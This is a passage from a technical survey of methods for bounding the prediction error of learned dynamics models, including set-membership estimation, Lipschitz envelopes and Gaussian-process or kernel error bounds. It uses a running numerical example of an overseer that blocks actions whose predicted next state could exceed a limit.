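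The inputs and the noise affect the width of the feasible set. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos et al., 2026) points out that a disturbance proportional to the input can prevent the set from shrinking to the true parameter. Suppose θ\* = 0.77, the inputs z stay between −2 and 2, and the noise is always 0.05z. The noise never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, and the data are identical to noiseless data from a system with θ = 0.82. Least squares, which picks the parameter with the smallest sum of squared residuals, would return 0.82 instead of 0.77. The feasible set always contains both values, so it remains valid, but it can never be narrower than 0.05.

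Hjalmarsson and Ljung (1993), in *A discussion of “unknown-but-bounded” disturbances in system identification*, would not call this noise, because they argue that a disturbance is by nature independent of the input and that anything else belongs to the system. Under this definition, they show that the parameter estimates converge even for disturbances with no statistical description. The result requires the experimenter to control the input, which an overseer of somebody else's system usually cannot do.

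The proof also assumes that the true system has the form θ\*z, with parameters that do not drift. The running example violates this assumption. All the data come from states between 0 and 1, where the true next state is 0.8x plus noise. If the overseer assumes a straight line through the origin, the feasible set narrows around 0.8 as the data accumulate. At x = 3, the predicted next state is then at most about 2.5 including noise, so the overseer lets the system exceed the limit of 3.2. More data from the same range would narrow the feasible set further without correcting the error.

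Suppose the overseer allows for a bend at x = 1 by adding a second term, θ₂ × max(0, x − 1). This term is zero at every data point, so the data rule out no value of θ₂. The feasible set is therefore unbounded in θ₂, and so is the error set at x = 3, unless someone limits θ₂ on other grounds.

### How fast the set shrinks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, proved the first rates at which the feasible set shrinks for linear dynamical systems. The simplest case, where z = 1 at every observation, shows why the set can shrink quickly. The feasible interval then runs from the largest y minus 0.1 to the smallest y plus 0.1, so its width is 0.2 minus the gap between the highest and lowest noise values so far. For noise spread uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average width after T observations is 0.4/(T + 1). The error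 of least squares falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T, because least squares averages the noise.

| Observations | Average width of the feasible interval | Width of a 95% interval from least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| 99 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| 9,999 | 0.00004 | 0.0023 |

An observation with noise near +0.1 rules out almost every θ below the true value, and one with noise near −0.1 rules out almost every θ above it. Observations with noise far from either extreme rule out hardly anything.

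The theorem of Li and colleagues extends this to systems with several state variables and controls. The next state is an unknown matrix A times the current state, plus an unknown matrix B times the control input, plus noise. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The noise stays within W in every coordinate, averages zero, and is independent from step to step with the same distribution.
- States and controls remain bounded, and together they vary enough in every direction, whatever has happened before. Engineers call such inputs exciting. Adding a little random noise to the controls is one way to get them.
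- The noise comes close to its limit: in each coordinate, it falls within any distance ε of W, and of −W, with some positive probability q(ε).

Only the limit W matters for validity. The other conditions are there to make the set small.

The proof divides the T steps into blocks of length m. For any wrong model, exciting inputs make it very likely that each block contains a step at which the model's prediction differs clearly from the true model's. If the noise at that step is close enough to the appropriate end of its range, the observation eliminates the wrong model. A model at distance δ from the truth therefore survives all the blocks with probability at most about (1 − q(cδ))^(T/m), where c is a constant. A finite grid of directions is enough to cover the infinitely many wrong models.

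For uniform noise, q(ε) is proportional to ε, so the survival probability is small once δ is well above m/T. Since m only has to grow like log T, the diameter of the set shrinks like 1/T up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√T for least squares.

The dependence on dimension looks much worse. With n state variables and k controls, the bound on the diameter grows like n^1.5 × (n + k)², while the bound for least squares grows like √(n + k). Li and colleagues suspect that their proof makes the bound too loose, because in simulations with up to 25 state variables, set membership did not scale significantly worse than least squares.

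They also simulated a linearised model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight, with four state variables and two controls, which makes 24 unknown coefficients. Under both uniform and truncated Gaussian noise, the feasible sets were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares, and they shrank faster. In another simulation, a controller had to satisfy its constraints under every model still in the set. When it used feasible sets, it soon tracked its target as well as a controller given the true model, but it took longer to do so with least-squares regions.

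These comparisons favour set membership in two ways. The researchers drew the noise from a box and, in the basic version, gave the method the exact box, so the experiments don't test whether anyone would know the box in practice. The least-squares regions also came from general theorems whose constants can be very conservative.

### When nobody knows the noise limit

An overseer who is unsure of the noise limit can assume a generous one, but any excess over the true limit leaves uncertainty that more data can't remove. In the case with z = 1, suppose the overseer assumes 0.2 when the true limit is 0.1. The interval's width is then 0.4 minus the gap between the largest and smallest noise values. That gap can't exceed 0.2, so the interval stays at least 0.2 wide however much data the overseer collects. Li and colleagues prove that in general the set shrinks as fast as before, but only down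 to a neighbourhood of the truth whose size is proportional to the excess in the assumed limit.

A limit that is too small is worse, because it can exclude the true model. This can happen when the limit is learned from data in the obvious way, by choosing the smallest W for which some model fits every observation. For the two observations above, this gives W = 0.05, which leaves only θ = 0.8. But the true θ could be 0.77, with noise values of 0.08 and 0.01. The estimated limit would then rule out the true model and leave the overseer with a wrong one and an apparent error of zero.

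The estimate never exceeds the true noise limit. The true model fits the data with residuals no larger than that limit, so the best-fitting model's largest residual can't exceed it either. The estimate is usually too low, because the noise in the data may not have reached its limit and the fitted model absorbs some of the noise. Li and colleagues bound the shortfall by a sum of two terms, one for each effect, and both terms shrink with more data.

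The corrected method, UCB-SME (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), adds a margin to the estimated noise limit. Under the same kind of noise, this margin shrinks like 1/T. With a chosen probability, the corrected limit is at least as large as the true one, and the set then contains the true model. The set still shrinks at the rate 1/T, but the guarantee is now probabilistic instead of worst-case.

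The margin depends on how strongly the inputs excite the system and how often the noise comes near its limit, neither of which the overseer normally knows. In the Boeing simulation, the researchers used a formula with the right dependence on time and dimension, multiplied by a hand-tuned constant of 0.01. The corrected limit approached the true one from above, but the theorem doesn't cover a constant chosen this way.

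Rare shocks make it hard to estimate a disturbance limit from data. Suppose that ordinary noise stays within 0.1, but once in 10,000 steps on average someone opens a loading door and shifts the state by 1.0. A thousand observations have a 90% chance of containing no such event. If they contain none, the data suggest a limit of about 0.1, and no calculation on those data alone can show that a larger one is needed.

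The noise limit must also cover errors in measuring the state. If the overseer measures z with an error v, the residual contains an extra term θ\*v, whose size depends on the parameter the overseer is trying to find. *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (2025) replaces this term with a worst-case value, and finds that any overestimate has the same effect as a loose noise limit. For example, if the current and next state can each be off by 0.05, and θ\* is at most 1, the limit has to rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

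### Other noise shapes and nonlinear systems

The first theorem required the noise to fill a box with equal sides. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extended it to any bounded convex shape. One example in the paper is a power grid where some locations have much more renewable generation than others, and therefore larger disturbances. Using one box big enough for all the disturbances would keep the true model in the set, but the set might not shrink, because the noise would never reach some faces of the box.

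The proven rate depends on the shape of the set that bounds the noise. If the set has flat faces, uniform noise lands within ε of a given face with a probability proportional to ε, and the rate remains 1/T. If the set is a ball, only a thin cap lies near any boundary point, so noise lands there less often and the proven rate in n dimensions falls to T^(−2/(n+1)). For four state variables, this is slower than least squares. On the Boeing model, however, the method did only slightly worse with a ball than with a flat-faced set, so this bound too is probably far from tight.

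In *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved the 1/T rate for nonlinear systems whose unknown parameters multiply known functions of the state and action, called features. One example is a pendulum, where gravity enters through the sine of the angle. Another is a neural network that uses the common GELU activation function and has every layer except the last frozen. The feasible set for such a network contains all the last layers that fit the data.

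The method assumes that some last layer reproduces the real system exactly. If the best one is off by up to 0.05, the overseer has to add 0.05 to the noise limit and must know that this bound holds for all the states of interest.

Musavi and colleagues also require the features to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so a feature cannot be zero throughout the range of the data and nonzero elsewhere. Random inputs are then enough to learn every parameter. Their counterexample, which is smooth but not analytic, resembles the running example. One feature is zero until the state exceeds 4, and the random inputs and noise never push the state above 3. In a simulation, the feasible set kept its initial width for that feature's parameter but narrowed for the other parameter.

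### Limiting the slope instead of choosing a formula

For many learned world models, nobody can write down a family of formulas that is certain to contain the truth. An overseer still needs some prior assumption, as Milanese and Taragna (2005) also note, but can use a weaker one, the limit K on the slope of the model error (its Lipschitz constant) from the previous section. The feasible set then consists of all error functions that stay within this limit and fit the data.

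Let r_i be the residual at the observed state x_i. It equals the model error plus noise of at most W, so the error there is between r_i − W and r_i + W. Moving from x_i to another state x can change the error by at most K × |x − x_i|. Every observation thus gives an upper and a lower limit at x, and the tightest of each count:

> upper limit at x = the smallest value of r_i + W + K × |x − x_i| over all observations
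>
> lower limit at x = the largest value of r_i − W − K × |x − x_i| over all observations

As functions of x, these bounds are called the upper and lower envelopes. Neither envelope has a slope above K and, if any function fits the data, both pass within W of every residual. Each envelope therefore belongs to the feasible set and could be the true error function, so nobody can tighten the bounds without further assumptions.

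In the running example, take a single observation at x = 1 with a residual of zero, and W = 0.1.

| State x | True model error | Limit with K = 0.5 | Limit with K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | ±0.35 | ±0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | ±0.6 | ±0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | ±1.1 | ±0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | ±1.6 | ±0.7 |

With K = 0.5, the true maximum slope, the limits hold everywhere. At x = 3 the upper limit on the next state is 2.4 + 1.1 + 0.1 = 3.6, so the overseer blocks the action. With K = 0.2, the limits are wrong from about x = 1.33 onwards. At x = 3 the upper limit is only 3.0, so the overseer allows the action and the system exceeds 3.2.

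More observations at x = 1 would narrow only the part of the band that comes from noise, which is 0.1 out of 1.1 at x = 3. An observation at x = 2 would help much more. If its residual were 0.5, the error at x = 3 would have to lie between −0.1 and 1.1. This observation would also show that K = 0.2 is wrong, because that constant limits the error at x = 2 to at most 0.3, while the new residual requires at least 0.4. No error function with K = 0.2 would fit both observations, so the feasible set would be empty. An empty feasible set can serve as an alarm during operation, but only after the system has reached a region where it had no earlier observations.

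The next family of methods also bounds functions by their roughness, but measures it with a kernel instead of a maximum slope.

### Planning with an estimated slope

Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, estimate the Lipschitz constant from data and use it to plan robot movements. They first collect the regions around the training points into a trusted domain. Within it, the model error is at most

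> ε = K × b + e

where b is the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error on the training points. In a one-dimensional illustration with K = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12, the bound comes to 0.19.

The planner accepts a step only if the resulting state stays inside the trusted domain even after an error of ε, and no obstacle lies within ε of the path. It also checks that a feedback controller can correct the deviation at every step, so errors don't accumulate. This correction requires at least as many controls as state variables, which excludes many machines.

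The method estimates K by drawing pairs of points from the domain, dividing the change in model error by the distance between the points, and recording the steepest slope in each batch. The maxima from many batches should follow one of three known distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. If a goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject it, the method fits it to the maxima and uses its upper end plus a margin as K. This value is meant to exceed the true constant with probability ρ. The method needs three such constants, so the whole guarantee holds with probability ρ³, or about 93% for the ρ of 0.975 used in the experiments.

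The bound held in simulation. For a six-dimensional quadrotor, ε was 0.134 and the largest deviation from a plan was about 0.01. None of 500 planned flights around obstacles ended in a collision. For a seven-joint robot arm reaching around a table, the largest deviation in 20 runs was 0.107, just below the bound of 0.111. A planner that used the same kind of learned model without the trusted domain drove the arm into the table.

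The 93% is uncertain because the statistical theorem behind the fit holds only as the number of pairs per batch goes to infinity, and failing to reject a distribution doesn't show that it is the right one. One of the arm experiments used 275 additional data points to estimate the steepest slope over a 14-dimensional space of joint positions and commands. A narrow steep region could easily lie between those points.

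The method also assumes that the real system is deterministic, because noise would distort the slopes. If two observations are 0.001 apart and noise raises one by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the noise alone produces an apparent slope of 200.

An estimated slope also can't be relied on outside the region that supplied the samples. In the running example, the model error is zero between 0 and 1, so every slope estimated there is zero too. An overseer who used that estimate at x = 3 would wrongly certify the model as perfect. Knuth and colleagues avoid this by sampling from the whole trusted domain and keeping the robot inside it. An overseer could do the same by blocking every action that leads outside the domain, which is safe but would rule out much of what makes a capable system useful.

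### Computation and dimension

With box-shaped noise, each observation adds two linear inequalities per state variable. Finding the highest prediction in the feasible set is then a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For the Boeing model, 1,000 observations give 8,000 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily, but the number grows as long as the system runs. Engineers therefore often replace the exact set with a simpler one around it, such as an ellipsoid or a zonotope (a symmetric shape with flat faces). The simpler set still contains the true model if it contains the whole feasible set. Li and colleagues note that the convergence rates of these approximations are unknown.

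Slope limits need little computation but a lot of data. Suppose every state variable ranges from 0 to 1, K is 0.5, and the overseer wants distance from the data to add no more than 0.05 to the error. If distance is the largest difference in any variable, every state must have an observation within 0.1. This requires 5 observations for one variable, 15,625 for six, and 1.2 billion for thirteen.

Musavi and colleagues' simulated drone has thirteen state variables, but the laws of motion give a formula for its behaviour with only seven unknown numbers. Because that formula was known, set membership could narrow down all seven from ordinary flight data. Overseers without such a formula can either cover only a small region around familiar behaviour or assume that only a few variables matter, an assumption they again have to justify.

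### Whether a hard noise limit is credible

Li and colleagues defend the assumption of bounded noise with the examples of wind gusts on an aircraft and heat entering a building. Both have physical limits, and engineers have long records of them. The assumption is harder to defend for a software agent on a shared computer, where the noise includes everything other users and programs do between two steps. They might even delete the whole project, and a noise limit wide enough to allow for that would let almost any model pass every test. But a limit of zero can be reasonable in an isolated test environment where the same command always gives the same result.

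The noise must stay within the limit at every step, because a single violation can permanently remove the true model from the set. If the noise exceeds the limit with probability 0.1% at each step, the chance of no violation in 1,000 steps is 37%. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it will eventually exceed any fixed W.

Brändle and colleagues replace the limit on each noise value with a limit on the noise's overall variability across the dataset. This allows occasional large values, and the set contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. However, the noise must be independent from step to step, with tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The original proof was so short because it assumed nothing about how the noise arises, and this method loses that advantage. The guaranteed rate at which the set shrinks is also slow. Making the set ten times smaller can take 10,000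 times as much data, compared with 100 times for least squares and about ten times for set membership with a tight limit.

The method also requires knowing the noise variance. If the assumed variance is too large, the set may never shrink to a point. If it is too small, the set eventually becomes empty, and the overseer can at least tell that the assumption was wrong.

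## Gaussian-process and kernel bounds

Gaussian-process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy observations and measures the uncertainty of its estimate. For an overseer, the unknown function is the model error e, and the observations are residuals. The usual error set is a band given by the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty, which is small near the data and grows away from them. The band's guarantee depends on which of two incompatible assumptions is made about e, although both lead to bands of the same form.

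### How the regression works

The user first chooses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that describes how closely the values of e at two inputs are related. Two common choices are:

> exponential kernel: k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|)
>
> squared-exponential kernel: k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²)

The exponential and squared-exponential kernels both equal 1 when the inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart. The exponential kernel suits functions with kinks, while the squared-exponential kernel suits very smooth functions. Users also choose a length scale, which divides the distance between inputs, and a variance, which multiplies the kernel, often by fitting both to the data.

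Suppose there are n observations, with residuals r = (r1, ..., rn) at inputs x1 to xn. Let K be the table of kernel values between the observed inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each of them, λ the assumed variance of the noise, and I the identity matrix. Then:

> estimate: μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ r
>
> variance: σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

With a single observation and either of the kernels above, these reduce to μ(x) = k(x, x1) × r1/(1 + λ) and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x1)²/(1 + λ). The observation moves the estimate towards its residual and lowers the variance, and both effects fade with distance. Far from all data, μ approaches 0 and σ approaches 1, their values with no observations.

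The residuals enter the formula for μ but not the one for σ. With a fixed kernel, σ therefore depends only on where the data are, and is the same whether the world model predicted every observation perfectly or missed them all badly. If the user fits the kernel's variance to the data, the residuals do affect σ, but this can make the band worse. In the running example, the residuals between 0 and 1 are only noise, so a good fit would put the variance near zero and the band would be far too narrow at x = 3.

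### Two readings of the same band

The error set has the form μ(x) ± βσ(x), and the two readings differ in how they justify β.

In the Bayesian reading, the true error function e is a random draw from a prior over functions. Under this prior, the values of e at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances given by the kernel. If the noise is also normal, e(x) is normal given the data, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so a β of 1.96 gives 95% coverage at a single input.

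Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, extended this to all inputs in a region. They lay a grid over the region, choose β large enough for the bound to hold at every grid point simultaneously, and add an allowance for the inputs between grid points. For a one-dimensional region of length 4, a grid constant of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, their formula gives a β of about 4.2. With the same settings in six dimensions, β is 8.8. The allowance depends on the largest slope of e. If the kernel is smooth enough, they can use the prior to derive a limit that this slope probably stays below. The exponential kernel is not smooth enough, because functions drawn from its prior are too jagged to have a maximum slope.

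The 95% coverage is an average over functions drawn from the prior, but an overseer deals with one world model and one real system. If the actual error function is unlike most draws from the prior, the band can fail to contain it for every dataset.

In the frequentist reading, e is fixed and only the noise is random. A limit B on the norm of e in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) replaces the prior. The RKHS consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = a1 k(c1, x) + a2 k(c2, x) + ..., and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of f is the sum of ai × aj × k(ci, cj) over all pairs i and j. It is large for functions that take large values or change quickly relative to the kernel's scale. For both kernels above, a function with norm at most B has absolute value at most B everywhere, so this bound on e holds without any data.

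Srinivas and colleagues published the first bound of this kind in 2010. Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2017 version is now the most common in the analysis of safe optimisation, according to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. It sets

> β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where R measures the spread of the noise and δ is the allowed failure probability. The maximum information gain γ is the most that a given number of observations could reveal about a function drawn from the prior. With this β the band holds at all inputs and all times at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

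The maximum information gain is hard to compute, and some later versions replace it with a quantity calculated from the data. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) point out in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* that the theorem also requires the user to set λ slightly above 1, however small the real noise is, which widens the band.

| | Bayesian reading | Frequentist reading |
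|---|---|---|
| True error function | A random draw from the prior | Fixed, with norm at most B |
| What the probability covers | The draw of the function and the noise | The noise |
| What someone must supply | A kernel that describes the prior | A kernel and a number B |

### Why draws from the prior have infinite norm

It is tempting to treat the two assumptions as roughly equivalent, since they use the same kernel. In fact, a function that satisfies one almost certainly violates the other. The exponential kernel shows why, because its norm has a simple formula. For functions on the region from 0 to 4:

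> norm² = ½ (f(0)² + f(4)²) + ½ ∫ (f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx

Over a short step of length h, a draw from the prior typically changes by √(2h), so the square of its average slope is 2/h. Multiplying by h and by ½ gives a contribution to the squared norm of about 1 per step. Steps of 0.01 divide the region into 400 pieces, so the norm at that resolution is about 20. The norm grows without limit as the steps get finer.

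A draw from a Gaussian-process prior has infinite RKHS norm with probability one whenever the kernel's RKHS has infinitely many dimensions. The draw is a sum of infinitely many independent components, and each adds 1 to the squared norm on average.

Lederer and colleagues see an advantage in the Bayesian assumption, because the RKHS is usually small compared with the set of functions that the prior supports. For the squared-exponential kernel, the prior supports every continuous function, while the RKHS contains only analytic ones. But the Bayesian guarantee is an average over the prior, so it need not hold for a given continuous function.

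### The running example at x = 3

In the running example, the true model error is zero up to x = 1 and then rises. No analytic function can do this, and every function in the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel is analytic. The error is therefore outside that RKHS, and no finite norm bound B is correct for it.

The squared-exponential kernel also makes the band misleadingly narrow. Suppose the overseer could observe the error between 0 and 1 without noise. As the observations fill the interval, σ(3) falls towards zero, because only one analytic function can match the error on the whole interval. For any fixed B, the band at x = 3 therefore shrinks around zero, even though the true error there is 1.0. Noise slows the fall in σ but doesn't make the assumption behind the band true.

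The exponential kernel works better. The error function is 0 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = 4, the integral of its square is 2.25, and the integral of its squared slope is 0.75. Its squared norm under this kernel is therefore ½ × 1.5² + ½ × (2.25 + 0.75) = 2.625, and its norm is 1.62.

For data without noise, the following bound appears in Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*:

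> |e(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) × √(B² − N²)

N is the norm of μ, the function of smallest norm that passes through the data, so any function that fits the data has squared norm at least N². If the true value at x differs from the prediction by d, any function that also passes through this value has squared norm at least N² + (d/σ(x))². The true function is one such function, and its squared norm is at most B², so N² + (d/σ(x))² ≤ B². Solving for d gives the bound.

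In the example all observed errors are zero, so μ and N are zero. With the exponential kernel and exact data, σ to the right of the data depends only on the nearest observation, which is at x = 1, so σ(3) = √(1 − exp(−4)) = 0.99. The bound at x = 3 is 1.62 × 0.99 = 1.61.

| State x | True model error | σ(x) | Bound with B = 1.62 | Bound with B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | ±1.29 | ±0.40 |
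| 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | ±1.51 | ±0.46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | ±1.61 | ±0.50 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.00 | ±1.62 | ±0.50 |

With B = 1.62, the overseer calculates that the next state could be as high as 4.1, including 0.1 for noise. This is above the system's limit of 3.2, so the overseer blocks the action. With B = 0.5, the bound is false from about x = 1.92 onwards. At x = 3, the overseer calculates a next state of at most 3.0 and allows the action, and the system exceeds its limit.

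Both values of B fit the data equally well. At x = 3 the bound is almost exactly B, so the overseer learns little beyond the value that was assumed. Unlike the band from a slope limit, this one rises steeply just beyond the data, because the exponential kernel allows sudden changes, and then levels off at B. At x = 1.5 it is already five times the true error.

### Separating missing data from noise

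The classic bounds multiply σ by a single factor that includes the effect of noise, so their allowance for noise is largest far from the data, where σ is large. But the prediction there hardly depends on any observation, so noise has little effect on it.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound the two effects separately. The estimate is a weighted sum of the residuals, μ(x) = Σ hi ri, where the weights are the entries of (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x). Each residual is the model error at xi plus noise wi, so:

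> e(x) − μ(x) = [e(x) − Σ hi e(xi)] − Σ hi wi

The bracket contains no noise, and its size is at most B × s(x), where s(x)² = σ²(x) − λ Σ hi². The remaining sum contains only noise, and its bound depends on what the user knows about the noise. This bound is usually a multiplier times the spread of the noise times the size of the weights, √(Σ hi²). A grid then extends the result to the whole region, much as in Lederer and colleagues' method. The table gives multipliers for a grid of 401 points and a failure probability of 5%.

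| What the user knows about the noise | Example | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| It never exceeds a limit | The running example | 4.6 times the limit, or less if the variance is small |
| Its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's | Thermal noise in a resistor | 4.6 |
| Its tails fall off exponentially | Errors in wind power forecasts | 4.6, or 20.8 applied to the largest single weight if that is more |
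| Only its variance | Log-normal noise, as in company sizes | 127 |

The last multiplier is so large because it grows with the square root of the number of grid points, while the others grow roughly logarithmically or more slowly. Teutsch and colleagues concede that this limits its use. They suggest either a bound for one input at a time, which is a weaker guarantee, or a method that discards extreme observations, which requires a limit on the size of the unknown function.

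In simulations with up to 1,000 observations, the new bounds for well-behaved noise gave smaller total uncertainty than a widely used bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis in every setting, and the advantage grew with the number of input dimensions. A 2021 bound by Fiedler and different co-authors was up to 7.5% tighter when data were scarce, but its noise term grows with the square root of the number of observations.

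In a control test where part of the system's dynamics was unknown, the controller could use an input only if the safety constraint held for the whole band. With plenty of data, it found a permissible input in more of the 1,000 test states with the new bound than with the older ones, so an overseer using the new bound would block fewer actions needlessly.

In the running example, better treatment of the noise barely improves the bound at x = 3. With one observation at x = 1 and λ = 0.01, its weight is 0.13, so noise of up to 0.1 can shift the estimate by at most 0.013. Nearly all of the bound is B × s(3), which stays the same.

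Reed and colleagues separate the two effects in a similar way for bounded noise, but their probabilistic guarantee covers one input at a time. They extend it to a region by using the bound's largest width there. The bound then holds at each input in the region with at least the promised probability, but the noise values that make it fail can differ between inputs. An overseer who compares many candidate actions needs a uniform bound, and Teutsch and colleagues rightly say that bounds of this kind are not uniform.

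### Set membership over functions

If the noise never exceeds a limit W, an overseer can drop probability altogether. The feasible set then contains every function that has norm at most B and fits each residual to within W, and the error set at x is the range of their values:

> upper limit at x = the largest f(x) among all f with norm at most B and |ri − f(xi)| ≤ W for every i

This is set membership with a norm limit in place of the slope limit. As with the envelopes, no valid bound can be tighter under the same assumptions. The feasible set contains infinitely many functions, but the one with the highest value at x is always a weighted sum of kernels centred at the data and at x, so a computer only has to find a finite number of weights.

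Suppose the running example has a single observation, at x = 1, with a residual of zero. With W = 0.1, B = 1.62 and the exponential kernel, the extreme function equals 0.1 at x = 1 and 1.62 at x = 3. The bound with exact data was 1.61, so noise barely changes it here either.

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, solved a version in which the sum of the squared noise values is bounded. Their bound again has the form μ ± βσ, but λ no longer describes the noise and is instead a free parameter. The user searches for the value of λ that gives the tightest bound at each x. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so an overseer short of time can stop the search early. For models with finitely many parameters, the bound reproduces Fogel's 1979 set-membership result for linear regression.

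A year later, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to limits on individual noise values and to several outputs at once. The paper's example is a drone in wind that blows harder horizontally than vertically, so the noise in its measured accelerations depends on its tilt. A general-purpose solver took 0.7 seconds on average to compute the exact bound from 100 data points and five minutes from 1,000. An overseer who must approve actions in real time would have to use fewer data points or accept a looser bound.

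The 2025 paper also compares the optimal bound with a probabilistic one on random functions, using up to 1,000 observations. The optimal bound was much tighter with few observations, but it eventually stopped improving while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking. The probabilistic method assumes independent, zero-mean noise, which averages out over many observations. The optimal bound covers the worst case, so it must allow for noise that always shifts the observations in the same direction.

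The better choice depends on whether the noise is independent. Lahr and colleagues warn that the shrinking band can be misleading if the noise is not independent. For example, with the disturbance of 0.05z from the previous section, a probabilistic band would have shrunk around the wrong value.

### Choosing the wrong kernel

A value of B has meaning only for a given kernel. The running example shows this if we replace its exponential kernel with exp(−|x − y|/ℓ), where ℓ is the length scale, and keep the exact data.

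| Length scale ℓ | True norm of e | σ(3) | Bound at x = 3 with the true norm | Bound at x = 3 with B = 1.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.52 | 1.00 | ±3.52 | ±1.62 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.99 | ±1.61 | ±1.61 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.57 | ±1.28 | ±0.93 |

The bound is valid for each length scale if it uses the correct norm, though its width varies. Changing the length scale from 1 to 10 while keeping B = 1.62 lowers the bound to 0.93, below the true error of 1.0.

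For these kernels, a wrong length scale changes only the norm. Fiedler and colleagues point out that for squared-exponential kernels, it can put the true function outside the RKHS, even if the function is in the RKHS of the same kernel with another length scale. Users often adjust the length scale while the system runs, and theoretical guarantees for that practice are only slowly emerging.

A common defence of assuming that the true function lies in the RKHS is that the RKHS of many kernels contains a close approximation to every continuous function. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, call the assumption generally non-restrictive for this reason. The defence works only if the noise limit includes the remaining approximation error and B is at least the norm of the approximating function. If the true function is outside the RKHS,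 that norm grows without limit as the approximation improves. In the running example with the squared-exponential kernel, an overseer must choose between a large approximation error and a large B, and has no data beyond x = 1 to help with the choice.

### Who can supply B

Most evidence on this comes from safe optimisation, where an algorithm tunes a machine and may try only settings it can show to be safe. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm, tries a setting only if a lower bound on the machine's performance stays above a threshold. An overseer who allows only actions that pass a worst-case check relies on a bound in much the same way.

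Fiedler and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the band with β = 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, using the correct kernel and 10,000 datasets per function. On average, the true function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation was 3,882, which is possible only if the band failed very often for some functions and rarely for others. An overseer has only one function and can't know whether it is one for which the band often fails.

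They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, with three choices of β:

| How SafeOpt set β | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Theoretical formula with a norm bound of 2.5, which was too small | 1,338 |

The formula had a target failure rate of 1%. The theory works if B is right but gives no protection if B is too small. Choosing a very large B isn't practical, because the algorithm may then be unable to identify any new setting as safe. Fiedler and colleagues add that users can't tell which values of B would be cautious.

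Their main claim is that nobody can currently derive B from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. Mathematicians can describe the RKHS norm in many ways, for example as an energy that penalises high frequencies or as the limit of calculations on ever more points. These descriptions explain what the norm measures, but an engineer can't use them to turn knowledge of a machine into a number. Calculations from observed values give only lower limits because, as Maddalena and colleagues show, the norm of the function fitted to exact data never exceeds the true norm. In the running example, that lower limit is zero.

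Reed and colleagues, by contrast, write that users can formally bound B with an existing technique. Any such technique needs further knowledge about the function, because data alone can't rule out a tall bump between observations. In simple cases that knowledge can be enough. If the overseer in the running example knows that e is zero from 0 to 1 and that its slope never exceeds 0.5, the formula for the exponential kernel gives a norm of at most 1.62.

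But an overseer who knows the slope limit gets a tighter bound without the kernel. With exact data, the slope limit alone gives ±1.0 at x = 3, while going through B gives ±1.61. Norms for systems with many state variables typically involve higher derivatives, and the squared-exponential kernel's norm involves derivatives of every order. Engineers rarely have limits on these higher derivatives, so Fiedler and colleagues seem right about most systems an overseer would meet.

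#### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to learn B during operation. Their algorithm generates thousands of random functions that fit the data so far, averages their norms and adds a statistical margin. A neural network supplies a first estimate. In a toy example with a true norm of 1, the algorithm required a B of 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

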